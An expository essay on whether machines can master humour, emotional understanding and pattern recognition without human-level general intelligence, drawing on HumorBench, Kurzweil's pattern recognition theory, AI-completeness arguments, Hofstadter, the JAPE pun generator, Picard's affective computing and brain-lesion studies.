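# Whether machines can master humour, emotional understanding and pattern recognition without human-level general intelligence

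## What it would mean for these abilities to be separable from general intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), psychology and philosophy disagree about whether a machine can master humour, emotional understanding and pattern recognition without human-level general intelligence. Facts about particular systems settle some of the dispute, but a good part of it comes from ambiguous words. "Humour" names several abilities that one machine may have in very different degrees, and a machine may have an ability "without" general intelligence in at least four senses.

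### The parts of each ability

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates HumorBench, its test of how well AI systems explain cartoons, with a cartoon from *The New Yorker*'s reader caption contest. A man in a suit with an American-flag pin on his lapel speaks at a podium in a forest clearing. His aides stand behind him, and a deer, a snake, a frog and some birds watch. The caption, a finalist in the contest, is "As a weasel, I need your vote."

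A machine might detect that the line is a joke. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) defines humour detection as deciding whether the writer of a text meant it to be funny. That is easy here, because captions under cartoons are nearly always jokes and a candidate who calls himself a weasel is odd enough for a crude filter to flag. In their survey *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a model can reach the right label through surface patterns that recur in its data and still be unable to explain what the joke means.

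Explaining the joke is harder. According to Narad and colleagues, a correct explanation of the weasel caption has to say that people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and that the caption plays on both meanings of the word, the animal and the insult. Liang and colleagues distinguish explanations that only describe a joke from those that name its mechanism. "A politician tells some animals that he is one of them" describes this joke accurately but doesn't explain why it is funny. The mechanism is that a candidate's usual claim to be one of the people sounds like a confession when he makes it to this audience. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) also distinguishes detecting a joke from explaining it. So does the psychologist Malte Elson, who lists recognition, understanding and generation as three abilities in *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?* (2025).

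Narad and colleagues separate explaining a joke from predicting whether people will like it. They argue that a joke's content is objective in a way that the audience's reaction is not, and they criticise earlier tests for measuring both abilities at once. Either ability could exist without the other. A machine could explain the weasel line perfectly without being able to predict whether readers would prefer it to a rival caption. With data on enough readers' votes, a machine could also predict the winning caption but be unable to explain why anyone laughed.

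A machine might also write a caption as good as this one. Liang and colleagues hold that writing humour well requires at least a partial understanding of its incongruity, target and tone. That is plausible for a caption to an unfamiliar cartoon, but perhaps less so for a pun that follows a fixed form.

A machine that understands a joke might or might not be amused by it. Prenger, Gilchrist and colleagues (2023), in *Establishing the Roles of the Dorsal and Ventral Striatum in Humor Comprehension*, treat getting a joke and enjoying it as distinct processes in people. *Verification of the Four-Stage Model of Humor Processing* describes a theory in which a person understands a joke once they have noticed an incongruity and resolved it. In this theory, amusement requires a further stage, elaboration, and may never follow.

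Humour comprehension is explaining why a joke works, judgement is predicting which joke people find funnier, and production is writing a joke that people find funny. Detection is a lesser ability than any of these, and amusement is different from all of them.

Emotion divides in much the same way. Suppose someone writes to a friend, "Fine, go without me." The friend may perceive that the writer is hurt, understand what caused it and how the feeling is likely to develop by evening, respond in a way that helps, and feel a pang. *Emotionally Intelligent People Use More High-Engagement and Less Low-Engagement Processes* sets out a standard scheme in psychology, the Mayer–Salovey model. In this model, people perceive emotions in faces, voices and behaviour; use their own emotional state to help them with a task; understand the causes and consequences of emotions; and manage their own and other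 people's emotions, which includes responding well to a hurt friend.

Emotional intelligence in this sense is an ability, which psychologists measure with tasks. A separate tradition asks people to rate their own emotional intelligence, but these ratings are largely unrelated to task scores. Only the tasks are of much use for testing machines, because a system trained on text in which many people describe themselves as good listeners can produce the same description on request.

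*A Comparison of the Ability Emotional Intelligence of Head Teachers* describes the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, which has 141 items and two tasks for each of the four branches of emotional intelligence. An item on managing emotions gives a person's emotional state, and the test-taker rates from 1 to 5 how well various activities would preserve the mood. Answering it doesn't require feeling anything. But the same study describes the branch of using emotion as a capacity to generate, use and *feel* emotions. By that description, a machine without feelings would by definition lack one of the four branches, whatever it scored on the items.

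"Pattern recognition" covers two rather different abilities. One is sorting, in which a system trained on a very large number of labelled photographs puts a new photograph into one of the classes it has learned. The other is finding an unstated rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. Given that "tar" becomes "rat" and "pins" becomes "snip", for example, a person can see that "loop" becomes "pool". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the two abilities separately in its inventory of human cognition. It puts classifying images, including facial expressions, under visual processing. It puts induction under what it calls on-the-spot reasoning, along with the ability to infer unstated classification rules from feedback. Systems that only sort are common, so the argument about general intelligence concerns finding rules, or abstract pattern recognition.

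"Pattern recognition" also has a much wider use. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, an interview with O'Keefe (2013), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil described the human neocortex as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers. If all thinking is pattern recognition, it can't be separated from general intelligence.

### What "general intelligence" includes

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different tasks, including new ones. The definition includes new tasks because a system with a large enough store of ready answers could do well on many familiar tasks without being able to handle a new one. Human-level AI is a system that matches people across the range of cognitive work. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence (AGI).

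Definitions of human-level AI differ, and forecasters who predict when it will arrive often have different ones in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sorts the definitions into families, one of which is based on the psychological testing of people. The clearest case is the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, who say an AGI can match or exceed the cognitive versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth) of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten broad abilities, from general knowledge and mathematics to memory and speed, and weight them equally. They say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a system could meet their standard without the specialised know-how of every profession.

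The definition of general intelligence can settle in advance whether an ability is separable from it. The inventory by Hendrycks and colleagues includes induction and theory of mind (attributing mental states to other people) but not humour, so a system could earn the full score without anyone having tested whether it can write a joke. Kurzweil's usage has the opposite result. CNNMoney's *Computers will overtake us when they learn to love* (2016) reports him saying at a public event that when he speaks of computers at human levels of intelligence, he does not mean logical intelligence: "It is being funny, and expressing a loving sentiment." A machine with no sense of humour then fails to be human-level by definition. Neither result is evidence about machines. Whether an ability is separable is a substantive question only if general intelligence means doing well on many *other* tasks, and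 one then looks at whether the disputed ability goes along with them.

Most of the machines in question are large language models, which are neural networks made of many simple connected units. Engineers first train a model to predict text, adjusting the strengths of its connections, called parameters, whenever it predicts badly. They then train it further to answer and to reason, partly by rewarding good outputs. Many recent models generate intermediate steps before they give a final answer. Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters, without designing in a particular skill. Engineers don't have to write a component for jokes when they scale a model, so if the model gets better at jokes, it does so along with its other abilities.

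A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In HumorBench, Narad and colleagues ask a model to explain a cartoon from its caption and a written description. A second model then checks the explanation against the points on the researchers' list, which for the weasel caption are the insult and the double meaning. This tests comprehension, but not judgement or production. It also doesn't test whether a model can read a drawing, because the description replaces the picture. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A benchmark of "humour" would have little construct validity if one treated its score for explanation as a measure of a sense of humour as a whole.

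### Four senses of "separable"

An ability is separable *in engineering* if someone can build a narrow system that has it. One working example would confirm this, such as a machine that writes good captions for unfamiliar cartoons and can do hardly anything else. A large language model with some extra training on jokes would not count, because the underlying network is still general. The system would also need to have the whole ability, not just part of it. Elson mentions JAPE, an early program that made puns from templates, but it is evidence of separability only for the kinds of puns its templates allow.

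The engineering claim is harder to refute, because failed attempts show only that nobody has managed it so far. Refuting it would take an argument that the ability draws on everything else. Researchers call a problem AI-complete when solving it fully would require human-level AI, and captioning cartoons is arguably such a problem. Understanding the weasel line takes some knowledge of animals, insults and how candidates talk. The next cartoon will require different knowledge, which no one can list in advance.

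In statistics, an ability is separable if scores on it vary independently of other scores. To test whether humour is separable, researchers can give many models the same benchmarks and use the correlations to check whether humour scores can be predicted from the others. Explaining jokes is separable from mathematics, for example, if a model's rank in one doesn't help predict its rank in the other. This sense of separability applies to a population of systems and has no meaning for a single machine.

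A high correlation would refute statistical separability without showing why the scores go together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) borrows a distinction from psychology between a general factor and a single capacity that causes the scores. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests. The factor can exist without the capacity. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and later models tend to be better than earlier ones at everything, so their scores could rise together even if quite different processes produced them.

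An ability is separable *in order of arrival* if machines reach the human level in it well before or well after they reach it in most other abilities. The order depends on the human standard used, so the standard should be the same for every ability. Comparing machines with the average adult in arithmetic but with professional cartoonists in humour would make humour arrive late simply because its standard was higher.

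An ability is separable *in experience* if a system can perform it without feeling anything. This would be confirmed by a machine that has no feelings but comforts people as well as a good friend does, or one that writes funny captions but is never amused. Researchers can measure the performance, but they have no agreed way to test for the absence of feeling, and a model's reports about its own feelings resemble text it learned from people who did have them. Evidence that performance beyond some point depends on feeling would count against the claim. For instance, systems that everyone agreed were without feelings might keep failing at the same sort of joke while improving at all the others.

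An ability can easily be separable in one of the four senses but not in another. A pocket calculator does arithmetic and nothing else, so arithmetic is separable in engineering. But it may not be separable in statistics, because the language models that are best at arithmetic may also be best at most other things. Or suppose that every model scores exactly 20 points lower for writing jokes than for physics, and that people score 70 on both tests. The models' scores are perfectly correlated, so the two abilities are not separable in statistics. But a model that scores 70 in physics scores only 50 for jokes. If scores rise by ten points a year, machines will match people at jokes two years after they match them at physics, so the abilities are separable in order. Finally, on experience, a machine might match people at every task and feel nothing. Every ability would then be separable from feeling,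 even if no ability were separable from any other.

The answer may also differ between parts of the same ability. A small program might reliably detect knock-knock jokes, but writing the weasel caption might still require general intelligence.

The field is divided among four views, which contradict one another less than they seem to because they rely on different senses of "separable". Kurzweil told O'Keefe that being funny and expressing love convincingly are "the cutting edges of human intelligence", and he thinks machines will reach these abilities last. Others hold that humour, emotional understanding and pattern recognition are separate skills, which narrow systems can have one at a time. A third view is that these abilities are by-products of scaling general models. Narad and colleagues take a similar position, as they treat understanding a joke as largely a matter of general reasoning.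 A fourth view is that no machine masters humour or emotion unless it feels something, however well it performs.

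## The view that humour and emotion are the last part of human-level intelligence

Kurzweil argues that humour and emotion will be the last part of human intelligence that machines master. He told O'Keefe in 2013 that if logical thinking were the essence of intelligence, computers would already be superior to people. They weren't superior overall, and he attributed people's remaining advantage to emotional intelligence, in which he includes humour. In *By 2029, computers will match human intelligence* (2013), an interview, he called responding appropriately to high-level emotions the most intelligent thing people do, because understanding emotion is key to understanding language, and language is key to understanding knowledge. If he is right, a machine that couldn't understand emotion would misread much of what people have written, including a good deal that isn't about feelings.

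He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, a date he has given since 1999. At the 2016 event, CNNMoney reported, he said that computers would by then have emotions and a personality. Others agreed that emotion would come last, but not that it would come by 2029. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), ten technologists gave their views on the future of AI and brainlike computing. One of them, Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, contrasted being a champion at chess or Go with traits like caring and empathy, which he thought machines might lack for a long time.

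Kurzweil also cited Watson as evidence that machines were making progress with humour. Watson had beaten the two best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a clue in a rhyming category asked for a long, tiresome speech delivered by a frothy pie topping. Watson answered "meringue harangue". This is wordplay, but the category had already revealed that the answer would rhyme, and the clue paraphrased both words. Finding two rhyming words that fit two descriptions falls far short of noticing, without such help, why a candidate shouldn't call himself a weasel.

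Kurzweil's later definition of human-level AI sounds quite different and gives humour no special place. According to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a podcast write-up from about 2025 that its publisher labels "AI-created, human-edited", he now defines it as matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time". If comedy counts as a field, the machine has to be as good as a professional comedian, which is much harder than getting jokes; otherwise, it needn't be funny at all.

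The two definitions can still pick out the same moment if Kurzweil is right about the order in which machines gain abilities. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he relies on the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a strict version by 2029. He argues that passing requires mastery of language and common sense. The machine would also have to hide some of its abilities, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would give it away. He thinks that by the time a machine can pass, it will be far better than the best humans in most fields. On this view, expertise comes first and human conversation, including joking, comes last, so any machine that is funny enough will also be an expert. But if machines learn to joke while they are still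 bad at some kinds of expert work, they will meet his 2016 standard and fail his 2025 standard.

Kurzweil also gives a reason to distrust anyone's sense of which ability machines will master last. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be among the most intellectually challenging things for a machine to do, and estimated that it was at least two decades away. Google presented a system that could do it the next month. Kurzweil concludes that a goal seems uniquely human until a machine reaches it, after which people think less of it, and that people therefore underrate progress. The same tendency could explain why humour looked like the last part of human-level intelligence in 2013, when machines couldn't yet do it. To show that humour really is the hardest part, he needs a reason that doesn't depend on what machines were bad at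 then, and the obvious place to look for one is his theory of the brain.

### The pattern recognition theory of mind

Kurzweil set out the theory in his book *How to Create a Mind* (2012) and summarised it in an interview with himself on the *About The Author* page of the book's website. The theory concerns the neocortex, the thin, folded outer layer of the brain where, he says, people do their thinking. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that the whole neocortex runs the same algorithm, whereas many neuroscientists hold that different regions of the brain run different ones. In his theory, the neocortex has 300 million pattern recognisers, each a module of roughly 100 neurons that learns a single pattern.

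In reading, the lowest modules respond to single strokes, such as the crossbar in a capital A. Their outputs go to modules for letters, and the module for A becomes active when it receives two slanting strokes and a crossbar. The letter modules feed modules for words in the same way. All these signals are probabilities, so a module can respond to an incomplete pattern. Signals also travel downwards. If a smudge covers one letter of "APPLE", the other four make the word likely. The word module then sends down a signal that makes the missing letter likely too, so the reader may not notice the smudge.

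Above the modules for words are modules for increasingly abstract patterns, and Kurzweil puts irony, beauty and humour among the high-level ones. The neocortex builds this hierarchy from a person's own thoughts and experience, so nobody is born with it. On this theory, someone who reads the weasel caption first recognises the words, then the two meanings of "weasel" and the familiar form of a campaign speech, and finally how these clash. Humour uses the same mechanism that recognises the letter A, so it needs no faculty of its own, but its inputs are the outputs of many other modules, which must all be in place first.

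The evidence for a single algorithm is that regions of the neocortex can take over one another's work. Kurzweil notes that people blind from birth process language in a region that normally handles edges and shading. He said nobody had yet built such a system because most programs ran on hardware that was too weak, engineers still fixed in advance most of the connections that a brain would learn, and even a perfect copy of the neocortex would need an education.

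The theory explains why humour should come after reading, but not why it should come after algebra. If the whole neocortex runs one algorithm, abstract mathematics presumably sits near the top of the hierarchy too, yet computers could do a lot of mathematics before they could read handwriting. Programmers could write down the rules of mathematics, so the computers didn't need a hierarchy of learned patterns. Nobody knows how to write down the rules for being funny. That is a decent reason to expect humour to come late among abilities that people program by hand, but it doesn't show that humour will come late among those that machines learn.

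Reviewers mostly attacked the theory's origins. *Early take on Kurzweil's 'How to Create a Mind'* (2012) quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who complained in his *New Yorker* review that Kurzweil had promised to reverse-engineer the brain to improve AI but had instead reverse-engineered his own companies' software. The philosopher Colin McGinn made the same point in a review excerpted in Berfrois' *Mind Out*, noting that Kurzweil had made his name with machines that recognise words and now claimed that pattern recognition was the secret of human thought. A correspondent in *The New York Review of Books* said the underlying mistake was to confuse analogues with homologues. A bird and a bee both fly, but one can't learn the anatomy of a bird's wing by studying a bee's. Computers and brains may likewise both recognise patterns but do it in different ways.

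Kurzweil says in the interview for How to Create a Mind that the mathematics of the neocortex turns out to be very similar to hierarchical hidden Markov models, a technique he helped to pioneer, and he treats the resemblance as support for the theory. Such a model infers something it can't observe, such as the word a person meant, from something it can, such as the sound, by using the probability that one thing follows another. Some critics say that a system like Watson has no "true understanding" because it works by statistics. Kurzweil replies that the brain also resolves ambiguities by weighing how likely each interpretation is, so if working by statistics rules out understanding, people don't understand anything either.

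This is a good answer to the charge that statistics can't amount to understanding, but it doesn't answer Marcus's objection. A brain could be thoroughly statistical without resembling a hidden Markov model. Its regions are interchangeable, which suggests that they share a method but doesn't show which one. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits the recent advances in AI to neural networks with many layers, which learn their own connections. So the technique he saw in the brain was not the one that succeeded, but his more general idea, that one learning method might serve for everything from recognising the strokes of a letter to recognising irony, has held up better.

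### Why some researchers call humour AI-complete

Researchers who study humour with computers came to a similar view without any theory of the neocortex. *Computers Learning Humor Is No Joke* (Winters, 2021) lists several works since 2001 that call humour AI-complete. Digital Trends reported that Binsted, who built the pun generator JAPE with Graeme Ritchie, still regards a machine that tells jokes as a kind of holy grail and contrasts the problem with chess.

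The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete" from computing theory. According to Data Skeptic's *Is Humor Truly AI-complete*, a machine that could solve one AI-complete problem could probably solve all the others after a practical amount of tinkering. The analogy is loose, because computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert every problem in a large class into that one. Nobody has shown how to convert a physics question into a joke so that getting the joke would answer the question. The case for humour is an informal argument, and it is easiest to see with a joke that Winters uses as an example: two fish are in a tank, and one says to the other, "You man the guns, I'll drive."

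The listener hears "fish" and "tank" and pictures an aquarium, probably without noticing the assumption. Aquariums don't have guns and nobody drives them, so the listener looks for another reading, remembers that a tank is also a military vehicle, and understands the line. To follow this, a system needs to know something about pet fish, armoured vehicles and what people assume. A machine that considered both meanings of "tank" from the start would never make the mistake, so it would have to infer that a human listener does.

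Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams offered an explanation of why jokes have this form in *Inside Jokes* (2011). People constantly have to act on assumptions, and a false one that goes unnoticed will corrupt whatever they infer from it. Winters reports their hypothesis that mirth evolved as a reward for finding and removing such errors. Jokes exploit this reward, as sweets exploit a taste for sugar that was once useful. If this is right, a joke can be about anything a person might be wrong about.

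One can then set out the argument as follows:

1. A joke leads people to assume something and then shows them that it is false.
2. The assumption may concern any fact, any social norm, or what somebody else believes.
3. So nobody can list in advance the knowledge that jokes will require.
4. So a system that gets every joke people get must know roughly what people know, and must be able to infer what they would assume.
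5. A system that can do this has human-level intelligence.

Much the same argument applies to emotion. Whether "Fine, go without me" is a sulk or a sincere offer may depend on a birthday, a debt or something that happened ten years ago, and nobody can list all such facts in advance either.

The claim that jokes need broad knowledge is well supported. The researcher Miller, who has analysed more than 10,000 puns, told WHYY's *No AI in humor* that humour is so hard for computers because it relies on background knowledge and common sense. The inference from broad knowledge to human-level intelligence is weaker. Getting a joke about quantum mechanics takes a little physics, but not the ability to do physics research or run a six-month project. A system that got every joke would need very broad knowledge, but it might still lack the depth of human experts in some fields, and Kurzweil's later definition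 requires depth in every field.

The AI-completeness argument also covers only unrestricted mastery, while a test measures performance on a sample. Winters describes a program from 2005 that distinguished one-line jokes from news with 97% accuracy, but with only 79% accuracy when the other texts came from a general collection of English. He suspects that it had learned which words are common in jokes, such as "bar" and "mother-in-law". The argument doesn't imply that this program had human-level intelligence. Much harder tests have the same limitation. A model that explains 95 cartoons out of 100 has the knowledge needed for those 95, but the argument is about every cartoon that someone might draw.

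A better test would use new jokes on topics the machine's makers hadn't anticipated, and check whether the score falls as the topics become more obscure. The machine shouldn't need a perfect score to pass, because people miss jokes too. Most Americans would miss a joke that depends on the rules of cricket, but they would usually get it after someone explained the relevant rule. Perhaps the fairest standard is that a machine should get jokes on about as wide a range of topics as a person does, and get most of the rest once it has the missing fact.

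Even if humour is AI-complete in the full sense, it need not come last. If solving humour is enough to solve everything else, nothing else can lag far behind it, so humour arrives together with the final pieces of general intelligence. The argument also doesn't establish when that will happen. Winters concluded in 2021 that a full sense of humour was still far off, but that judgement was about the language models of 2020, which usually reproduced the form of a joke without being funny. *Can Computers Create Humor?* concludes that progress in the field will require solving some hard problems in AI, which leaves open how soon they will be solved.

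### Hofstadter's whole minds

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was an early and influential defender of the view that abilities like these come only with a whole mind. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might be as temperamental as a person. He thought emotions, too, would arise from the organisation of an entire mind, and that a programmer couldn't program them in directly. By the same reasoning, nobody could build a sense of humour as a separate part.

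Hofstadter saw early on that funny output proves very little. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, he told Kim about a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that strung together random words along random grammatical paths. Some of the sentences were very humorous, but he decided that the words meant nothing to the program because they weren't tracking anything in the world. In his view, symbols acquire meaning when they correspond to real things consistently and over a long time.

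Hofstadter turned out to be wrong about chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In the interview he describes this as the first of a series of shocks, followed by programs that played Go, translated between languages, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. He had once expected that it would take hundreds of years to produce anything even remotely like a human mind. By the time of the interview, part of him thought that machines would eclipse people in five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. He said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. The change was less sudden than that suggests, because he had been saying such things in private since at least 2014, while publicly criticising language models, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*,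 a post that collects excerpts from the interview.

He was most surprised that so much could come from a feed-forward network, in which signals travel in one direction only, and this made him suspect that the human mind is less mysterious and less complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books. (Signals do travel one way in the steps that produce each word, but the model then takes that word as input for the next one, which creates a kind of loop.) He still didn't trust the systems, and told Kim that ChatGPT had recently offered a proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, a claim that fails for *n* = 1. A few days after the interview came out, The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quoted his warning that it is a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world.

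Hofstadter changed his mind about the date and about how complicated a mind has to be, but he seems to have kept the link between ability and mind. He argued that if the systems' words have meaning, there are ideas behind them, and that ideas imply thinking, which brings some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knows how far down it we are. After Deep Blue, one might have expected him to conclude instead that language, like chess, had turned out not to need a mind. His inference to consciousness is very shaky, but he had some reason to treat language differently from chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, while systems like ChatGPT could write verse, translate and answer questions. His 1979 view would lead one to expect roughly this, with several abilities arriving together.

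## The view that they are separate skills

People who regard humour, emotional understanding and pattern recognition as separate skills expect machines to master each one the way Deep Blue mastered chess, without being able to do anything else. They argue that people use general intelligence to make jokes because they have it, but that an engineer may find a simpler method. Support for this view comes partly from narrow programs built in the 1990s and partly from people who lack one ability but have others.

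### A program that makes puns

In *An implemented model of punning riddles*, Binsted and Ritchie describe the first version of JAPE, which made only one kind of riddle. The answer was always a common phrase with one word either replaced by another that sounds the same or used in its other meaning.

The program used a list of ordinary facts about words, such as that a spring cabbage is a green vegetable and grows in a garden. A second list held words that sound alike and words with two meanings, such as "lemon", which is a fruit or a bad car. The program chose words from these lists using six schemata, each specifying how the words in a pun must be related, and used templates to turn these words into a question and an answer.

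In Britain, a "woolly jumper" is a sweater, but "jumper" can also mean something that jumps. One schema requires something associated with "woolly" and something associated with the second meaning of "jumper", and the word list supplies a sheep and a kangaroo. A template then turns these into the question "What do you get when you cross a sheep and a kangaroo?" The same schema with a different template produces "What do you call a sheep that can leap?" Finally, the program checks that it hasn't accidentally used the same word twice and that its nonsense phrase isn't a real one.

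No single part of this process is funny. In *Can Computers Create Humor?*, Ritchie argues that a program can only model the creation of humour if it starts from material that isn't humorous, because otherwise it may just be repackaging other people's jokes. To avoid slipping humour into the word list, Binsted and Ritchie had the entries written by volunteers who didn't know the program. The program produced 188 riddles, which 14 adults scored from 0 (not a joke) to 5 (really good), with an average of 1.5. Nine riddles got a 5 from one judge, but the other judge who read them gave none more than a 2.

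Adults are a hard audience for riddles of this kind, so children judged the next version, JAPE-2. At a science festival in Edinburgh, 122 children, most of them aged 8 to 11, listened to JAPE's riddles, riddles from published joke books, and questions with answers that weren't jokes. On average, 60% of the children who judged a JAPE riddle called it a joke, compared with 81% for the published riddles and just over 20% for the non-jokes. Among the texts they called jokes, they rated JAPE's 3.14 out of 5 for funniness and the published ones 3.57.

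*Evaluating humorous properties of texts* (Ritchie, Munro and colleagues, 2008) reanalyses the children's data and reports much smaller differences than these figures show. In its analysis, the children judged JAPE's riddles to be jokes 56% of the time, compared with 61% for the published riddles and 46% to 48% for the non-jokes. The two analyses also disagree about how many texts of each kind the children heard, so at least one of them probably contains an error. Both rank JAPE's riddles between the non-jokes and the published riddles, but in the second analysis they are not far above the non-jokes.

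Ritchie and colleagues also found that the children hardly agreed with one another about which texts were jokes. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.053, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The children's answers were split almost evenly between "joke" and "not a joke", so the low score can't be due to a problem the researchers warn about, which is that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same.

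The published riddles had an unfair advantage because a writer and an editor had already thrown out the bad ones, which JAPE couldn't do. When its riddles were restricted to those made from familiar and easily pictured words, children judged the remaining 20 to be jokes 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the published riddles, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Twenty riddles are too few to show that the program had caught up, but the improvement suggests that much of the original gap came from JAPE's inability to reject bad riddles.

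JAPE's failures show how little it understood. One volunteer had entered "hanger" as a kind of device, so the program's answer to a riddle about what kind of device has wings was "An aeroplane hanger." Another riddle, "What do you use to hit a waiting line? A pool queue", gets the meaning backwards, since a pool queue ought to be a kind of queue. A person would notice both mistakes immediately, but JAPE had no way to detect them.

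JAPE also couldn't do anything outside its templates. It could have stored both meanings of "weasel", but it had no information about what candidates say to voters, so it couldn't have written the caption about the candidate in the forest. It also had no reason to tell a joke and no audience. *The construction of a pun generator for language skills development*, by Manurung, Ritchie and colleagues, describes STANDUP, a much larger successor that helps children, particularly those with communication disabilities, to practise language. A child who tells one of STANDUP's puns supplies the occasion and the audience.

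Defenders of such programs hope to extend them to cover more and more of humour. According to Ritchie's *Can Computers Create Humor?*, the builders think that small models gradually make humour less mysterious, while critics such as the linguist Victor Raskin think that the models' mechanisms are too ad hoc to reveal anything about other kinds of humour. The argument that humour is AI-complete supports the critics. Programmers can add a template for every kind of pun, but they can't finish the word list if nobody can list in advance the knowledge that jokes require. JAPE, though, needed neither a large computer nor any training to produce its own kind of joke.

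### Recognising an emotion without having it

Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT, made a more ambitious proposal for emotion. In *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) proposed giving computers the ability to recognise emotions, express them and in some cases "have" them (her quotation marks). Her earlier technical report of the same title sorts computers into four groups, according to whether they can perceive emotion and whether they can express it. A computer could do both without feeling anything. She doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings, and when she called a computer frustrated, she meant only that it was in a certain state, such as having received too much conflicting information.

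She described recognition as a kind of sorting. From measurements of a person's voice, for example, the computer infers which of a few states, such as interest, joy or distress, the person is in. One technique she suggested for this was the hidden Markov model, which Kurzweil thought he saw in the neocortex. Such a system needs no general intelligence. It can also be trained on a single person, so people don't all have to express emotions in the same way.

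Picard illustrated the idea with a computer that teaches the piano. If the pupil is frustrated and making mistakes, the computer slows down and encourages them. If it detects distress but the pupil is playing all the right notes, the piece may be a moving requiem, or a key may be sticking. The recogniser returns "distress" in both cases, so to respond well the computer has to know something about requiems and pianos, or know that it should ask.

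She also imagined a computer that hears the winning lottery number, knows its owner played it and predicts that the owner will come in elated. Instead, the owner comes in distraught, perhaps because the ticket is missing. The computer has to understand a situation to make the prediction, and has to combine that understanding with what it sees in the owner's face to revise it. In the terms of the Mayer–Salovey model, perceiving emotion looks quite separable in engineering, while understanding its causes runs into the same problem as JAPE's word list.

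Picard only partly supports the view that they are separate skills. She thought a machine could not pass the Turing test without perceiving and expressing emotion, because a judge might describe a tragic accident and expect a fitting reply. She also thought computers would need emotions, or mechanisms like them, to make good decisions. Her main evidence for this came from people with brain damage, whom others cite as evidence that emotion and intelligence are separate.

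### What people lose and what they keep

If brain damage removes one ability and leaves another intact, the two must depend on at least partly different mechanisms. For humour, Ritchie and colleagues describe a test from two earlier studies of this question. Each of the 16 items has the beginning of a joke and four possible endings. In one, a girl falls off a cruise ship, her father promises half his fortune to save her, and a man jumps in and rescues her. The father then offers him the money, and in the four endings the man says he only wants to know who shoved him, tips his hat and loses his toupee, remarks that boats usually make him seasick, or says thank you because he needs the money.

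The first ending is surprising and makes sense of the story, since the man turns out not to have jumped. The toupee ending is surprising but has nothing to do with what came before, while the thank-you ending fits the story but isn't surprising. A person who picks the toupee therefore makes a different mistake from someone who picks the thank-you.

In 1983, Hiram Brownell and colleagues gave items of this kind to patients with damage to the right hemisphere of the brain and to people without brain damage. The patients chose the punchline less often, and their mistakes tended to be endings like the toupee. They still knew that a joke should end with a surprise, but they had trouble finding the one that fitted the story.

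In 1999, Prathiba Shammi and Donald Stuss tested humour in 21 patients, each with damage in a limited part of the brain, and 10 healthy people of similar age. Patients with damage to the right frontal lobe had the most trouble with humour, and they also smiled and laughed less. The right frontal lobe may contain a specialised mechanism for jokes, but scores on the humour tests were also related to scores for more general abilities, including working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. The damage may therefore have impaired a general ability that understanding jokes requires more than ordinary conversation does.

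The patients' mistakes look like failures of comprehension rather than signs of unusual taste, because people agree about what makes a joke even when they disagree about how good it is. Ritchie and colleagues showed 80 undergraduates the same stories, each with one of the endings attached. The students called the stories with punchlines jokes 96% of the time, but the stories with other endings only 13% to 22% of the time. Yet they disagreed about how funny the jokes were, giving roughly as many low ratings as high ones.

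The evidence for emotion is cleaner, although it comes from rats. Picard describes experiments by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, in which rats heard a tone and then got a shock to their feet. They soon feared the tone alone. They froze when they heard it, and their heart rate and blood pressure changed. LeDoux and his colleagues found that rats could still learn this fear after losing their auditory cortex, the part of the neocortex that processes sound, but not after damage to certain structures deeper in the brain. More complex sounds do require the cortex. So at least one simple emotional response doesn't need the part of the brain that people usually associate with higher thought.

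The best-known human case is Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. A brain tumour had damaged Elliot's frontal lobes. According to Picard, his IQ and other cognitive abilities were average or better, but his decisions were disastrous. When he had to choose a time for an appointment, he would compare the possibilities endlessly, apparently without the embarrassment most people would feel if someone was waiting. He also repeated bad choices instead of learning from them. Damasio hypothesises that people learn from experience to attach good or bad feelings to options, and that these feelings rule out most options before reasoning starts. On this account, Elliot had to consider every option because he had lost those feelings.

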